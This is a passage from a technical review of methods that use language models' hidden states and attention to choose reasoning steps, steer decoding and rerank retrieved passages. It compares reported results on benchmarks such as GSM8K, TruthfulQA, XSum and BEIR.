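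The probe was good at finding wrong steps. With Qwen3-8B, its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare errors, averaged 0.604, compared with 0.565 for the best process reward model and 0.278 for random scores. The gains from using scores to select solutions were much smaller. Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores, for example by taking the lowest. The table shows accuracy when the highest-scoring of ten samples is chosen, or of five for the planning tasks. The probe in the table reads hidden states and was trained on Qwen's own labels, and the reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

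| Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Text reward model | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 99.2 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 86.8 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 98.3 |
| ScienceQA | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 99.3 |
| MATH | 92.4 | – | 93.7 | 94.4 | 99.3 |
| ProofNet (proofs) | 74.1 | – | 76.0 | 78.5 | 97.8 |
| Trip planning | 8.1 | – | 7.2 | 13.1 | 36.2 |
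| Meeting planning | 5.5 | – | 5.5 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Calendar planning | 23.5 | – | 26.5 | 26.0 | 60.5 |

Ni and colleagues report voting results for only three benchmarks. The probe scored 1.5 points higher than voting on StrategyQA and 3.3 higher on ScienceQA, but 1.5 lower on GSM8K. The reward model did at least as well as the probe on all three, so beating voting did not require hidden states. The probe's advantage was on proofs and trip planning, where they compare it only with single samples and reward models. They also state that their probes were best on every benchmark except MATH, but this claim uses the best of four probe versions for each benchmark, and no single version was best on all of them.

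Results were weaker for a model that reasons at length before answering. A single sample from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode was right 52.8% of the time on average across five benchmarks. Using the probe to choose among ten samples raised this to 60.6%, the same as choosing by output probability, which needs no training. The best process reward model reached 63.0%. On ScienceQA, the probe's choice was less accurate than a single sample.

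Step scores can also be used to choose next steps while a solution is being generated. Ni and colleagues kept five partial solutions, sampled five next steps for each, and retained the five highest-scoring of the 25. With Qwen3-8B, choosing steps with a probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels gave an average accuracy of 76.6% over seven benchmarks, versus 71.6% for the better of two reward models. Compared with one ordinary sample, the probe raised accuracy on ProofNet from 74.1% to 95.6% but lowered it on MATH from 92.4% to 86.8%. One possible reason for the drop is that the labels mark whether a step is correct, not whether it makes progress, so restating the problem counts as a correct step.

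Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared step selection with voting more fully. They trained a linear classifier on right and wrong next steps, using the attention heads that best separated the two. Their system then chose each step by the average of the classifier's confidence and the step's length-corrected probability. Averaged over five text benchmarks, step selection beat a majority vote by 0.6 points with Llama 2 7B, 1.5 with the 13B version and 0.9 with the 70B version. It also beat a process reward model by about two points. Choosing steps at random often did worse than writing one ordinary solution, so the scores helped. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, step selection beat the vote by an average of 0.9 points. But on GSM8K that model did slightly better with one ordinary solution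 (85.3%) than with the vote (84.2%) or step selection (84.0%).

### Overturning the vote only on accumulated evidence

ARBITER starts from the majority answer and overturns it only if enough further evidence favours the runner-up. The first 24 samples give b₁ votes for the leading answer and b₂ for the runner-up. The model then summarises how each group of solutions interprets the problem, for instance which quantity the question asks for. It makes about 24 further attempts in which it states an interpretation before solving, and about four in which it receives one group's interpretation as a hypothesis to test. These attempts give the two answers f₁ and f₂ votes, and g₁ and g₂ votes. The system switches to the runner-up if

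Δ = log((b₂ + 1) / (b₁ + 1)) + r_f log((f₂ + 1) / (f₁ + 1)) + r_g log((g₂ + 1) / (g₁ + 1))

is above zero. Each r is the share of attempts that ended in one of the two answers, so a source that scatters its votes over other answers counts for less.

In an example from the paper, the first vote is 18 to 4 for the leading answer. The further attempts favour the runner-up by 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. With both r set to one, the three terms are −1.335, 0.442 and 1.609, so Δ is 0.716 and the runner-up wins. Adding up all the votes would have kept the leading answer, by 26 to 21. The four guided attempts had more influence than the original 24 samples. This is a risk because guided attempts are unreliable alone. When Cai and colleagues let them replace the vote on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 81.7%.

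Hidden states did help when used as additional evidence. Across three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, ARBITER overturned 168 majority answers. It corrected 78 errors and introduced 35, a net gain of 43 in 6,267 cases, or 0.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B improved most, from 51.6% to 54.6% on MATH, while Qwen3-4B did not improve on that benchmark. ARBITER makes more than twice as many attempts as the majority vote it was compared with, which could explain some of the gain. On GSM8K, however, a vote among 56 ordinary samples was no better than one among 24. Cai and colleagues did not run this check on the other two benchmarks, where the largest gains occurred.

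None of this uses hidden states, but an optional version adds a correction from a network that reads the hidden states of all the solutions in a group. The correction can shift Δ only up to a set limit. The network learns to predict what further attempts would favour, not which answer is correct. Without labelled data, the correction changed ARBITER's average accuracy by −0.1 to +0.5 points. When Cai and colleagues tuned it on labelled questions, the extra gain was 0.8 to 1.5 points. These ranges cover several versions of the network, so the upper ends may partly reflect luck.

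Earlier attempts to give hidden states a larger role went badly. One network that read them worked very well for abstention on GSM8K, raising accuracy from 94.2% to 98.8% when the system answered only the safer half of the questions. But every method that used the network to accept the model's own revisions made results worse, largely because only 5 of 362 proposed revisions fixed an error. As in Ma and Zhang's experiment, overruling the vote could also have spoiled far more answers than it corrected. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, switching to the runner-up would have corrected the answers to 36 questions and spoiled 680.

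### Correctness, or only a finished answer?

On Kirin's logic puzzles, a selector could beat a random choice simply by avoiding answers that never reached a readable conclusion. A probe that did only this would add little to a majority vote, which already ignores such answers. Comparing a probe with a majority vote therefore partly controls for this problem, but comparing it with single samples does not.

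SWIFT gives the most reason for concern. The tokens with the most extreme scores include numbers, the word "answer", the command that puts a box around the final answer, and the marker that ends the model's turn. In one example, the model gives "2 + 0.5x" as its final answer to a GSM8K problem about how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. SWIFT rightly gives this a low score, but a reader could reject it without doing the arithmetic, because it isn't a number.

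The CoinFlip results support the same conclusion. With Ministral, SWIFT chose a correct answer 57.8% of the time from 4 samples, 96.2% from 16 and 99.6% from 64. This is roughly what one would expect if one in five samples were correct and SWIFT nearly always picked a correct one when there was one. Guessing yes or no would be right half the time, so many of the wrong samples probably contained no valid answer.

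LiLaVe uses hidden states from the part of a solution where a missing or unfinished answer would show. On GSM8K, it also detected errors more easily in solutions sampled at higher temperatures, which are more likely to go visibly wrong. Ni and colleagues put each step on its own line, which removes some differences in layout, and they also examined length. Their probe beat two reward models on solutions of up to eight steps and roughly matched them on longer ones. These results show how well the probe works at each length, but not whether it gives higher scores to solutions of a certain length. In about 27% of steps, the most influential token was a full stop, much as in Ho and colleagues' experiments with head norms.

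Unlike Kirin, none of the three papers compares its probe with a selector that uses only length, format and completion. The best evidence that SWIFT uses more than these features is that it beat the further-trained Eurus by an average of 6.4 points on MATH. Eurus had access to the same surface features and had been trained on the same solutions, although this extra training was light.

Much of what these probes detect can also be detected from a different model's hidden states. Piotrowski and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on solutions generated by Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, and applied LiLaVe to Llama's hidden states. On MATH, the AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.93 from Phi's own hidden states. On GSM-Symbolic, Llama's hidden states gave the higher AUROC, 0.83 compared with 0.79. Most of LiLaVe's signal can therefore be recovered from the written solution, whether it comes from an algebra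 mistake or a missing last line.

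## How can internal signals guide the choice of text during decoding?

A system that only scores finished answers may have to discard a whole text because of one bad sentence. The score can also guide the model while it is still writing. One method samples several short continuations, or chunks, and keeps the best-scoring one. This resembles step selection in reasoning, except that each chunk is a fixed number of tokens. Another method uses the score to adjust the probability of each possible next token before the model picks one.

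Choosing among chunks only requires scoring text the model has already produced, whereas adjusting probabilities requires a separate score for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 in Llama 2). An ordinary probe would be far too slow for this, because the model would have to process each candidate token before the probe could score it.

### Keeping the best of eight chunks

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) chooses among candidate chunks of text based on where the model's attention goes. The method is for summaries and for questions that come with passages, so it selects for faithfulness to the source rather than truth.

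At each step, an attention head divides its weight between the source text (the context) and the text written so far. With N context tokens and t − 1 new tokens, the method computes two averages and a ratio for each head:

A_context = (total weight on the context) / N

A_new = (total weight on the new text) / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new).

Suppose an attention head puts 60% of its weight on a 500-token article and 40% on the 20 tokens written so far. The average weight per token is 0.0012 for the article and 0.02 for the written tokens, so the ratio is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.02), or 0.057. With 200 tokens written and the same split, the ratio would be 0.375. The ratio can therefore rise just because the text is getting longer. This could mislead a detector that compares different parts of a summary, but it matters less for choosing between chunks, which all start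 at the same point.

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each step yields 1,024 ratios. The method averages each head's ratios over a chunk and feeds the averages to a linear classifier of the same form as an ordinary probe. For training data, the model summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts. About half of the summaries contained at least one unsupported part. The results below come from a classifier trained only on the summaries.

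The classifier gives some heads positive weights and others negative weights. For the heads with negative weights, more attention to the new text is associated with faithful writing, perhaps because these heads keep the text consistent with itself. The classifier works better with both kinds of head, with an AUROC of 0.83 for the 100 most heavily weighted heads of either sign and about 0.75 for 100 heads of one sign.

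Generation then runs in a loop:

1. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each.
2. The classifier scores each continuation from its average ratios.
3. The system appends the highest-scoring one to the text.
4. The loop repeats until the model ends the text or reaches a length limit.

The method can't choose single tokens because the heads compute their weights from the text so far, before the model picks the next token. Every candidate token, whether a correct figure or an invented one, would therefore get the same score, just as every answer does when a probe reads the end of the question. A token can affect the ratios only at the following step, once the model has read it, so the last token of a chunk has no effect on that chunk's score.

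The table compares Llama-2-7B-Chat's results when different classifiers choose the chunks. The XSum column gives the percentage of 1,000 news summaries that GPT-4o judged faithful, and the other column gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. An entailment model is a language model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

| Chunks chosen by | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
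| No choice (greedy search) | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| Entailment model, same training data | 44.1 | 72.5 |
| Entailment model, 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |

The lookback classifier cut the number of unfaithful summaries from 510 to 414. The hidden-state classifier also chose among eight candidates but gained nothing on XSum, so sampling alone doesn't explain the improvement. When trained and tested on the same task, hidden states were better at detecting bad chunks, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 compared with about 0.86 for lookback ratios. But on a new task, hidden states fell to about 0.58, while lookback ratios reached 0.66. These AUROCs pool chunks from different texts, so they don't show how well either score ranks eight continuations of the same text.

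Chuang and colleagues also moved the classifier to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without retraining it. The larger model's heads don't correspond one to one with the smaller model's, so the researchers ran the same texts through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. With this map, the classifier raised the larger model's XSum score from 52.9% to 56.1%, about a third of the gain it gave the smaller model. It brought no significant improvement when they also moved it from summaries to questions.

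### Favouring tokens that gain probability in the upper layers

A method that adjusts single tokens needs a score that differs between them. An earlier method, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, proposed, gets one from the model's own output step, which turns the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every token. Applying the same step to an earlier layer gives an early prediction. In the paper's example, the right answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. Seattle has a similar probability at every layer, while Olympia gains probability in the upper layers. The method, whose name stands for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, favours tokens that gain. With q_last and q_early as the two predictions, the score of a token x is

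score(x) = log( q_last(x) / q_early(x) ).

Suppose the probability of Seattle rises from 0.40 at an early layer to 0.45 at the last layer, while that of Olympia rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The ratios are 1.1 and 4, so DoLa chooses Olympia even though Seattle is still more probable. A nonsense token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and be chosen instead. To prevent this, DoLa excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability, here 0.045. At each step, it uses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's, within a range of layers chosen on validation questions.

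Huang points out that disagreement between layers does not by itself show whether a token is factually correct. A token may gain probability because the model has recalled a fact, is following an instruction, or is becoming more confident in a mistake.

In the original experiments with the first LLaMA models, DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of truthful answers from 30.4% to 42.1% when it answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words. With 33 billion parameters, the share fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Without DoLa, the larger model declined to answer 38.1% of the questions, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. DoLa reduced this to 8.2%. Informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but some of the new ones were false. The paper therefore emphasises the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, which rose from 31.7% to 49.1% for this model. Refusals might still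 be better for a system that must avoid false statements.

### Looking for the answer in the prompt

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, look for traces of each candidate token in the prompt. If the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", the hidden state at "Music" may already point to Apple. Their method, Activation Decoding, applies the output step to the hidden state at every prompt position i, usually in an upper layer. The resulting probability of token v is s(i, v). The method turns these values into shares that add up to one across positions, then computes their entropy, which is low when a few positions stand out:

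aᵢ(v) = exp(s(i, v)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j, v))

E(v) = −Σᵢ aᵢ(v) log aᵢ(v).

The new probability of v is proportional to P(v) × exp(−λE(v)), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On short factual prompts, true answers tended to have lower entropy than false ones, and entropy separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.76.

Since E(v) depends only on the prompt, the decoder can calculate it for the whole vocabulary in advance. But each token then has the same penalty throughout the answer, no matter what the model has just written. The penalty in these formulas is also weak. Because s(i, v) lies between 0 and 1, the entropies of two tokens can differ by at most about 0.12. With λ at 0.5, in the middle of the range tried, this changes the odds between them by no more than about 6%. The reported effects look too large for such a small change, so the code may use a stronger penalty.

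Activation Decoding raised the accuracy of three sizes of Llama 2 chat model by 0.9 to 2.0 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 to 2.8 points on Natural Questions. On TruthfulQA, it had the same side effect as DoLa. The 70-billion-parameter model gave informative answers more often (90.0% instead of 78.3%) but truthful ones less often (65.7% instead of 68.8%). The 13-billion-parameter model also became less truthful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind often create new errors when they correct others.

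### Learning when to intervene

DoLa contrasts layers at every token, including those that only repeat the question or complete a common phrase. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, argue that this does harm in longer texts. Their method, ActLCD, makes a yes-or-no decision aₜ at each step:

- If aₜ = 1, the model chooses the next token by DoLa's score.
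- If aₜ = 0, it uses its ordinary prediction.

A small network uses the model's hidden states and early predictions to decide whether to contrast layers at each token. It learns from texts in which every token has a label for whether contrasting is appropriate there. It first learns to imitate the labels, then to maximise the total reward over a whole text while avoiding decisions that are rare in the labelled data. The reward is 2 points for correctly leaving a token alone, 1 for a correct intervention, −1 for an unnecessary intervention and −5 for a missed one.

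The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Model | TruthfulQA: greedy | DoLa | ActLCD | GSM8K: greedy | DoLa | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.3 | 59.2 | 68.9 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.4 | 66.2 | 71.8 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.1 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.3 |
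| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |

DoLa made four of the five models worse at mathematics and one less truthful, while ActLCD improved all five on both measures. With GLM-4, however, ActLCD lowered the share of informative answers by 4 points, and it slightly lowered the combined score for accuracy and coverage on long factual answers. *SLED*, a related method that adjusts the final scores based on how they change across layers, mostly made little difference in the same experiments, but it cut GLM-4's share of truthful and informative answers from 56.1% to 41.9%.

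A simpler rule is to contrast layers only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. On StrategyQA, this did worse than greedy search with four of the five models at all three thresholds tested. A learned decision therefore seems necessary, though it requires labelled data that DoLa doesn't need. Some of the mathematics gains also start from a low baseline score. Guo and colleagues got 80.4% on GSM8K from a single sample of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with ActLCD's 63.2%, probably because they used a different version of the model or a better prompt.

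### Using the scores from every layer

DoLa compares two layers by a fixed rule. Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, uses all of them and learns the rule from labelled examples, although only to choose between finished answers. (An unrelated measure of errors in image captions has the same name.) For an answer with tokens a₁, …, a_T, the score at layer ℓ is

s_ℓ = log p_ℓ(a₁) + log p_ℓ(a₂) + … + log p_ℓ(a_T),

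where p_ℓ is the prediction that the output step gives at that layer. In Sun's examples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores hardly change in the lower half of the model. They then rise in the upper half, faster for true answers than for false ones.

CHAIR summarises this series of scores by its mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and slope, and adds the model's actual output score as a sixth feature. A logistic regression with seven parameters turns the features into a probability that the answer is true. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test, CHAIR's top-ranked answer was correct 51% of the time with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 53% with Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 41% and 48% for ranking by output probability. About 15 labelled questions were enough for a stable gain. With fewer, many random draws of training questions produced a classifier that did worse than ranking by output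 probability.

Part of this gain may come from correcting for length. All six features grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and CHAIR rescales each answer's features by their own range, which cancels most of that growth. The output probability it is compared with isn't corrected for length, so it favours short answers. Length can't explain the gain on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where every option is a single letter. But the size of that gain is unclear, since the paper reports 3 points in one table and 11 in another for Llama 3, and the gain disappears when the prompt includes one worked example. Ho and colleagues' head norms did much better on TruthfulQA, reaching 78% with Mistral-7B-Instruct, though the baseline was also somewhat higher, at 54%.

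### Errors that appear too late

When text is chosen as the model writes it, a chunk can look fine and still make a later error almost unavoidable. Suppose an article reports the sale of a football club without giving the price, and a summary begins "The club was sold for". This chunk may score well because it contains no error yet, but the model is now likely to invent a figure. Azaria and Mitchell's example of "the republic of", written about a town in Morocco, has the same problem. A longer chunk is more likely to contain the error by the time it is scored. Results on XSum are consistent with this, since choosing chunks by lookback score produced faithful summaries 53.2% of the time with four-token chunks and 58.6% with eight-token chunks. But sixteen-token chunks brought no further gain, and on Natural Questions the shortest chunks did best.

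A system that adjusts single tokens has even less information to work with. Huang notes that once the wrong name is in the text, reweighting the next words may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which a dog shelter has four dogs and four toys. The DoLa solution begins by adding four more toys for the same dogs, and the rest of its calculation builds on that mistake. One remedy is to backtrack when confidence drops, deleting the text back to an earlier point. This gives the model extra attempts, so a fair comparison would allow other methods the same number of tokens or the same time.

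Choosing the highest-scoring chunk at each step may not produce the best text, even if every score is perfectly accurate. Suppose one opening scores 0.9 but its best continuation scores 0.3, while another opening scores 0.8 and has a continuation that scores 0.9. Always keeping the best chunk produces the first text, which averages 0.6, although the second averages 0.85. Beam search makes this less likely by keeping several partial texts, but it doesn't rule it out.

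Small risks also add up. If each chosen chunk had an independent 95% chance of being faithful, a summary of 20 chunks would be entirely faithful only 36% of the time. A system could stop when all the candidates score badly, but a classifier that only penalises unsupported claims may still give the best scores to chunks that say very little. The XSum results don't show whether this happened, because they measure faithfulness and not coverage. On general conversations, the lookback method didn't change the overall quality ratings given by GPT-4, which is somewhat reassuring.

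### Do these methods still work on current models?

Two surveys from 2026 cover this work, but neither includes new experiments. Wang and colleagues' August survey warns that the best layers for DoLa vary between datasets, so each task needs its own validation questions. It also notes that contrasting a large model with a small one sometimes makes the text worse. Huang's November survey illustrates DoLa's effects with the original results from LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model.

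New experiments often use old models too. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) chooses DoLa's early layer by comparing attention patterns instead of predictions. Its main results cover the first LLaMA models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. With Mistral, all three versions of the method scored within 0.2 points of DoLa. With LLaMA-7B, both DoLa and one of the new versions mostly chose the shallowest layers available, so choosing a layer separately for each token may matter less than intended.

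DoLa's results suggest that its gains may not carry over to newer models. The table combines results from three papers on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test. Chat and instruct models, unlike base models, have also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Ordinary probability | DoLa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 25.3 | 34.6 | Sakai and colleagues |
| Gemma-7B (base) | 31.5 | 36.8 | Sakai and colleagues |
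| Mistral-7B (base) | 30.8 | 35.1 | Sakai and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B (chat) | 33.5 | 33.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | 37.3 | 36.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 41 | 38 | Sun |
| Mistral-7B (instruct) | 48 | 38 | Sun |

DoLa raised the scores of all three base models, but it raised no other model's score by more than 0.2 points and lowered the score of Mistral's instruct version by 10 points. The papers used different set-ups, so this pattern is only suggestive. It also doesn't extend to answers that models write in their own words. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DoLa made Mistral's instruct version more truthful on such answers.

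*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that contrastive decoding does not reduce the number of objects invented by models that read images as well as text. It attributes the reported gains to a change in decoding behaviour, and recommends comparing any such method with greedy search and with a control that has no meaningful structure. DoLa's tendency to replace refusals with answers is a similar change, because it can raise a combined score without making the model's statements more accurate.

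None of these methods has been shown to help the large reasoning models now in use. ActLCD has the best results on relatively recent models, but those models date from 2024 and have at most 16 billion parameters. The evidence for lookback ratios comes only from Llama 2. The comparison between the lookback-ratio classifier and other classifiers is still a good template, because every classifier chose from the same number of chunks. Repeating it on a current open model, with a randomly chosen chunk as a further control, would show whether the attention signal still helps.

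## Can internal signals put the right retrieved passages first?

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system has to choose passages before the model writes anything, because a search engine can return dozens and the model usually reads only the top few. Lazaridou and colleagues' system often had the right answer in its paragraphs but failed to return that answer, so a better order could help a lot.

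The best order depends on the goal. A system may want passages that are relevant to the question, passages that help the model settle on an answer, or passages that are true. These goals often lead to the same order, but a web page that wrongly names York as a City of Culture is relevant and may well make a model more certain of a wrong answer. Most research on internal scores for passages concerns relevance, some concerns usefulness to the model, and very little concerns truth.

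### Attention as a measure of relevance

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, read relevance from the model's attention. Their method, In-Context Re-ranking (ICR), puts all the passages into one prompt, followed by the question. As the model processes the question, every attention head spreads its weight over the earlier text, and ICR adds up the weight that lands on each passage. The score of token j in a passage is

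s_j(Q) = (1 / |Q|) × sum of a_jk over all layers, heads and question tokens k,

where a_jk is the weight that question token k puts on token j, and |Q| is the number of question tokens. The question has to come last because tokens can only attend to earlier ones. Lookback Lens used similar weights to see how much a model attends to its source text as a whole, whereas ICR compares the passages with each other.

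Some text attracts attention whatever the question is. Titles, names and punctuation do, and so do passages near the beginning or end of the prompt. ICR therefore runs the model a second time with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracts the result:

s_j = s_j(Q) − s_j(N/A).

It then drops tokens that score more than two standard deviations below their passage's average and adds up the rest. Suppose passage A gets 12% of the attention with the real question and 11% with "N/A", while passage B gets 9% and 5%. B ranks first because the real question raises its share by four points and A's by only one. Without subtracting the "N/A" attention, the ranking score of Llama-3.1 8B fell from 38.1 to 28.8 on FiQA, a set of financial questions.

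The usual ranking score is NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for putting relevant passages near the top of the first ten. In its simplest form,

DCG@10 = rel₁ / log₂ 2 + rel₂ / log₂ 3 + … + rel₁₀ / log₂ 11,

where relᵢ is the relevance grade of the passage in place i. NDCG@10 divides this by the value for the best possible order. If only one passage is relevant, NDCG@10 is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes any lower. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

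Chen and colleagues compared ICR with RankGPT, which asks a model to list the passages' numbers in order of relevance. Both methods reordered the top 100 results of BM25, a standard search method that matches words. BM25 averaged 40.1 across 11 datasets. With Llama-3.1 8B, RankGPT raised this to 48.6 and ICR to 49.1. ICR's lead grows to 8.4 points when every query counts equally instead of every dataset, mainly because ICR does so well on FEVER, a large set of claims to check. With Mistral 7B, ICR led by 6.5 points even when every dataset counted equally, but Mistral wrote a correctly formatted ranking only 34% of the time. ICR can't make formatting errors because it writes no text, and it also cut the running time by more than 60%.

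Attention can also pick up links that the question leaves out. One test question asks for the spouse of a leading speaker against slavery who published an antislavery newspaper. Answering it takes a passage about the newspaper and another about Helen Pitts Douglass. The question doesn't mention Frederick Douglass, but his name connects the two passages and received more attention than average in both. On three datasets of such questions, ICR put 62.9% of the relevant passages in the top two places, compared with 56.6% for RankGPT.

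### Which heads to read

ICR adds up all the heads, including many that have nothing to do with finding information. An earlier alternative, called QR heads, keeps only the heads that put the most weight on the relevant passage in a set of labelled examples. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, point out that such a head may put just as much weight on irrelevant passages. They score a head h by

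S(h) = exp(s⁺ / t) / [exp(s⁺ / t) + Σ exp(s⁻ / t)],

where s⁺ is the head's score for the relevant passage, the sum covers its scores for the irrelevant ones, and t sets how much small differences count. Suppose one head gives the relevant passage 0.30 and an irrelevant one 0.29, while another head gives them 0.20 and 0.05. The QR rule prefers the first head. With t = 0.1, the two heads get values of 0.52 and 0.82 for S, so the new rule prefers the second.

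Tran and colleagues computed S for every head on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 similar but irrelevant ones. They kept the best eight heads, less than 1% of the total, and called them CoRe heads. Because these heads are mostly in the middle layers, removing the last half of the layers barely changed the ranking quality, and it cut memory use by about 40% and running time by about 20%.

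Other researchers choose the attention heads separately for each question or train the model to rank better. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteHead, in which a small network uses the question's hidden states to predict which heads will rank its passages well. The network learns from an offline search that tries combinations of up to eight heads for each training question.

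Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadRank*, found that passages in the middle of a long prompt tend to get nearly identical attention scores. They select heads by a rule like that of Tran and colleagues, with a penalty for heads that spread their attention widely. They then train the model so that the more relevant of two passages gets more attention from these heads. The main loss term is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), the same pairwise loss that probes can use for answers. The pairs always come from neighbouring relevance grades, so the model has to learn fine distinctions. Other terms keep the scores close to those of the original model and spread out the scores in the middle of the list. They trained on only 211 queries, which supplied about 91,000 to 200,000 pairs.

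The table shows average NDCG@10 in four comparisons. BEIR is a collection of retrieval datasets, and BRIGHT contains questions whose right passage takes some reasoning to find.

| Comparison | Original order | All heads (ICR) | QR heads | CoRe heads | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues: Llama-3.1 8B, BEIR, 40 passages | 49.1 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 | – |
| Wang and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, 11 datasets, 40 passages | 38.8 | 40.1 | 44.7 | 44.3 | 46.7 (HeadRank) |
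| Tian and colleagues: Llama-3.1 8B, BEIR, 200 passages | 38.4 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 50.5 (RouteHead) |
| Tian and colleagues: Llama-3.1 8B, BRIGHT, 100 passages | 13.7 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 19.8 (RouteHead) |

Every method improved on the original passage order on average, but the ranking of the methods changed between experiments. CoRe heads did best in the experiments that introduced them, but did worse than using all the heads when Tian and colleagues tested them on BEIR with longer lists. On BRIGHT, CoRe heads beat QR heads again. No fixed set of heads seems best for every kind of question. Choosing heads for each question improved on the best fixed set by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in these two comparisons.

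HeadRank's lead also partly reflects its training data. Two of the 11 test datasets resemble its training queries, and its gains on those two were especially large. On the other nine, HeadRank averaged 43.3 and QR heads averaged 42.2, a lead of 1.1 points instead of the 2.1 across all 11.

The averages also include losses on some datasets. In the first row, the initial ranking comes from a neural search method, which is stronger than BM25. With Llama-3.1 8B, CoRe heads improved that ranking on ten datasets and worsened it on five. The largest loss was on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, where the score fell from 30.3 to 22.7. Tran and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to using one standard instruction for every task, and report that instructions written for a particular dataset can help substantially.

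### Letting the model reason before it ranks

All of these methods measure attention from the question, which may not name the thing to look for. In *Re3Rank*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) first have one model read the question and passages and write out its reasoning. A second model then reads the same text with the reasoning added, and each passage is scored by how much attention two selected heads give it from the reasoning instead of the question. For the question about the speaker against slavery, the reasoning could name Frederick Douglass, and attention from that name could raise the score of the passage about Douglass's wife.

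Yan and colleagues trained both models together on 38,000 questions. Training the first model is awkward because it writes discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts to improve the ranking. They used a common workaround called the straight-through estimator. The second model reads the actual words, but the training step treats each word as a blend of all possible words, weighted by probabilities that can change gradually.

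The version with 4 billion parameters averaged an NDCG@10 of 82.2 over nine benchmarks with 50 passages per question. The original order scored 70.3, and QRRanker, a trained ranker of the same size that uses attention from the question, scored 79.1. The reasoning made the method slower, at 0.81 seconds per question compared with 0.28. A version with 0.6 billion parameters took 0.26 seconds and still scored 79.7.

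Much of the improvement comes from training, which raised the score from 76.1 to 80.3 when the question was used. Replacing the question with written reasoning added 1.4 points without training and 1.9 with training. The largest gain over QRRanker, 11 points, was on NarrativeQA, which also supplied 12,000 of the training questions.

Reranking also improved answers on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. When a separate model received only the top three excerpts, reranking raised its F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) by 16 to 19 points. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether the written reasoning was correct. If the model inferred the wrong name, attention from that name might favour passages about the wrong person.

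### Keeping the passage that makes the model most certain

A relevant passage can still confuse a model or tell it nothing new. SeaKR, which Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SeaKR*, ignores relevance once the search engine has returned its results, and keeps the passage that leaves the model least uncertain. It works as follows:

1. The search engine returns three passages.
2. The system builds a separate prompt for each passage, with the question and any reasoning written so far.
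3. The model writes 20 sampled continuations of each prompt.
4. For each continuation, the system records the hidden state of the final token, which marks the end of the text, at the middle layer.
5. It computes how much the 20 hidden states differ and keeps the passage with the smallest value.

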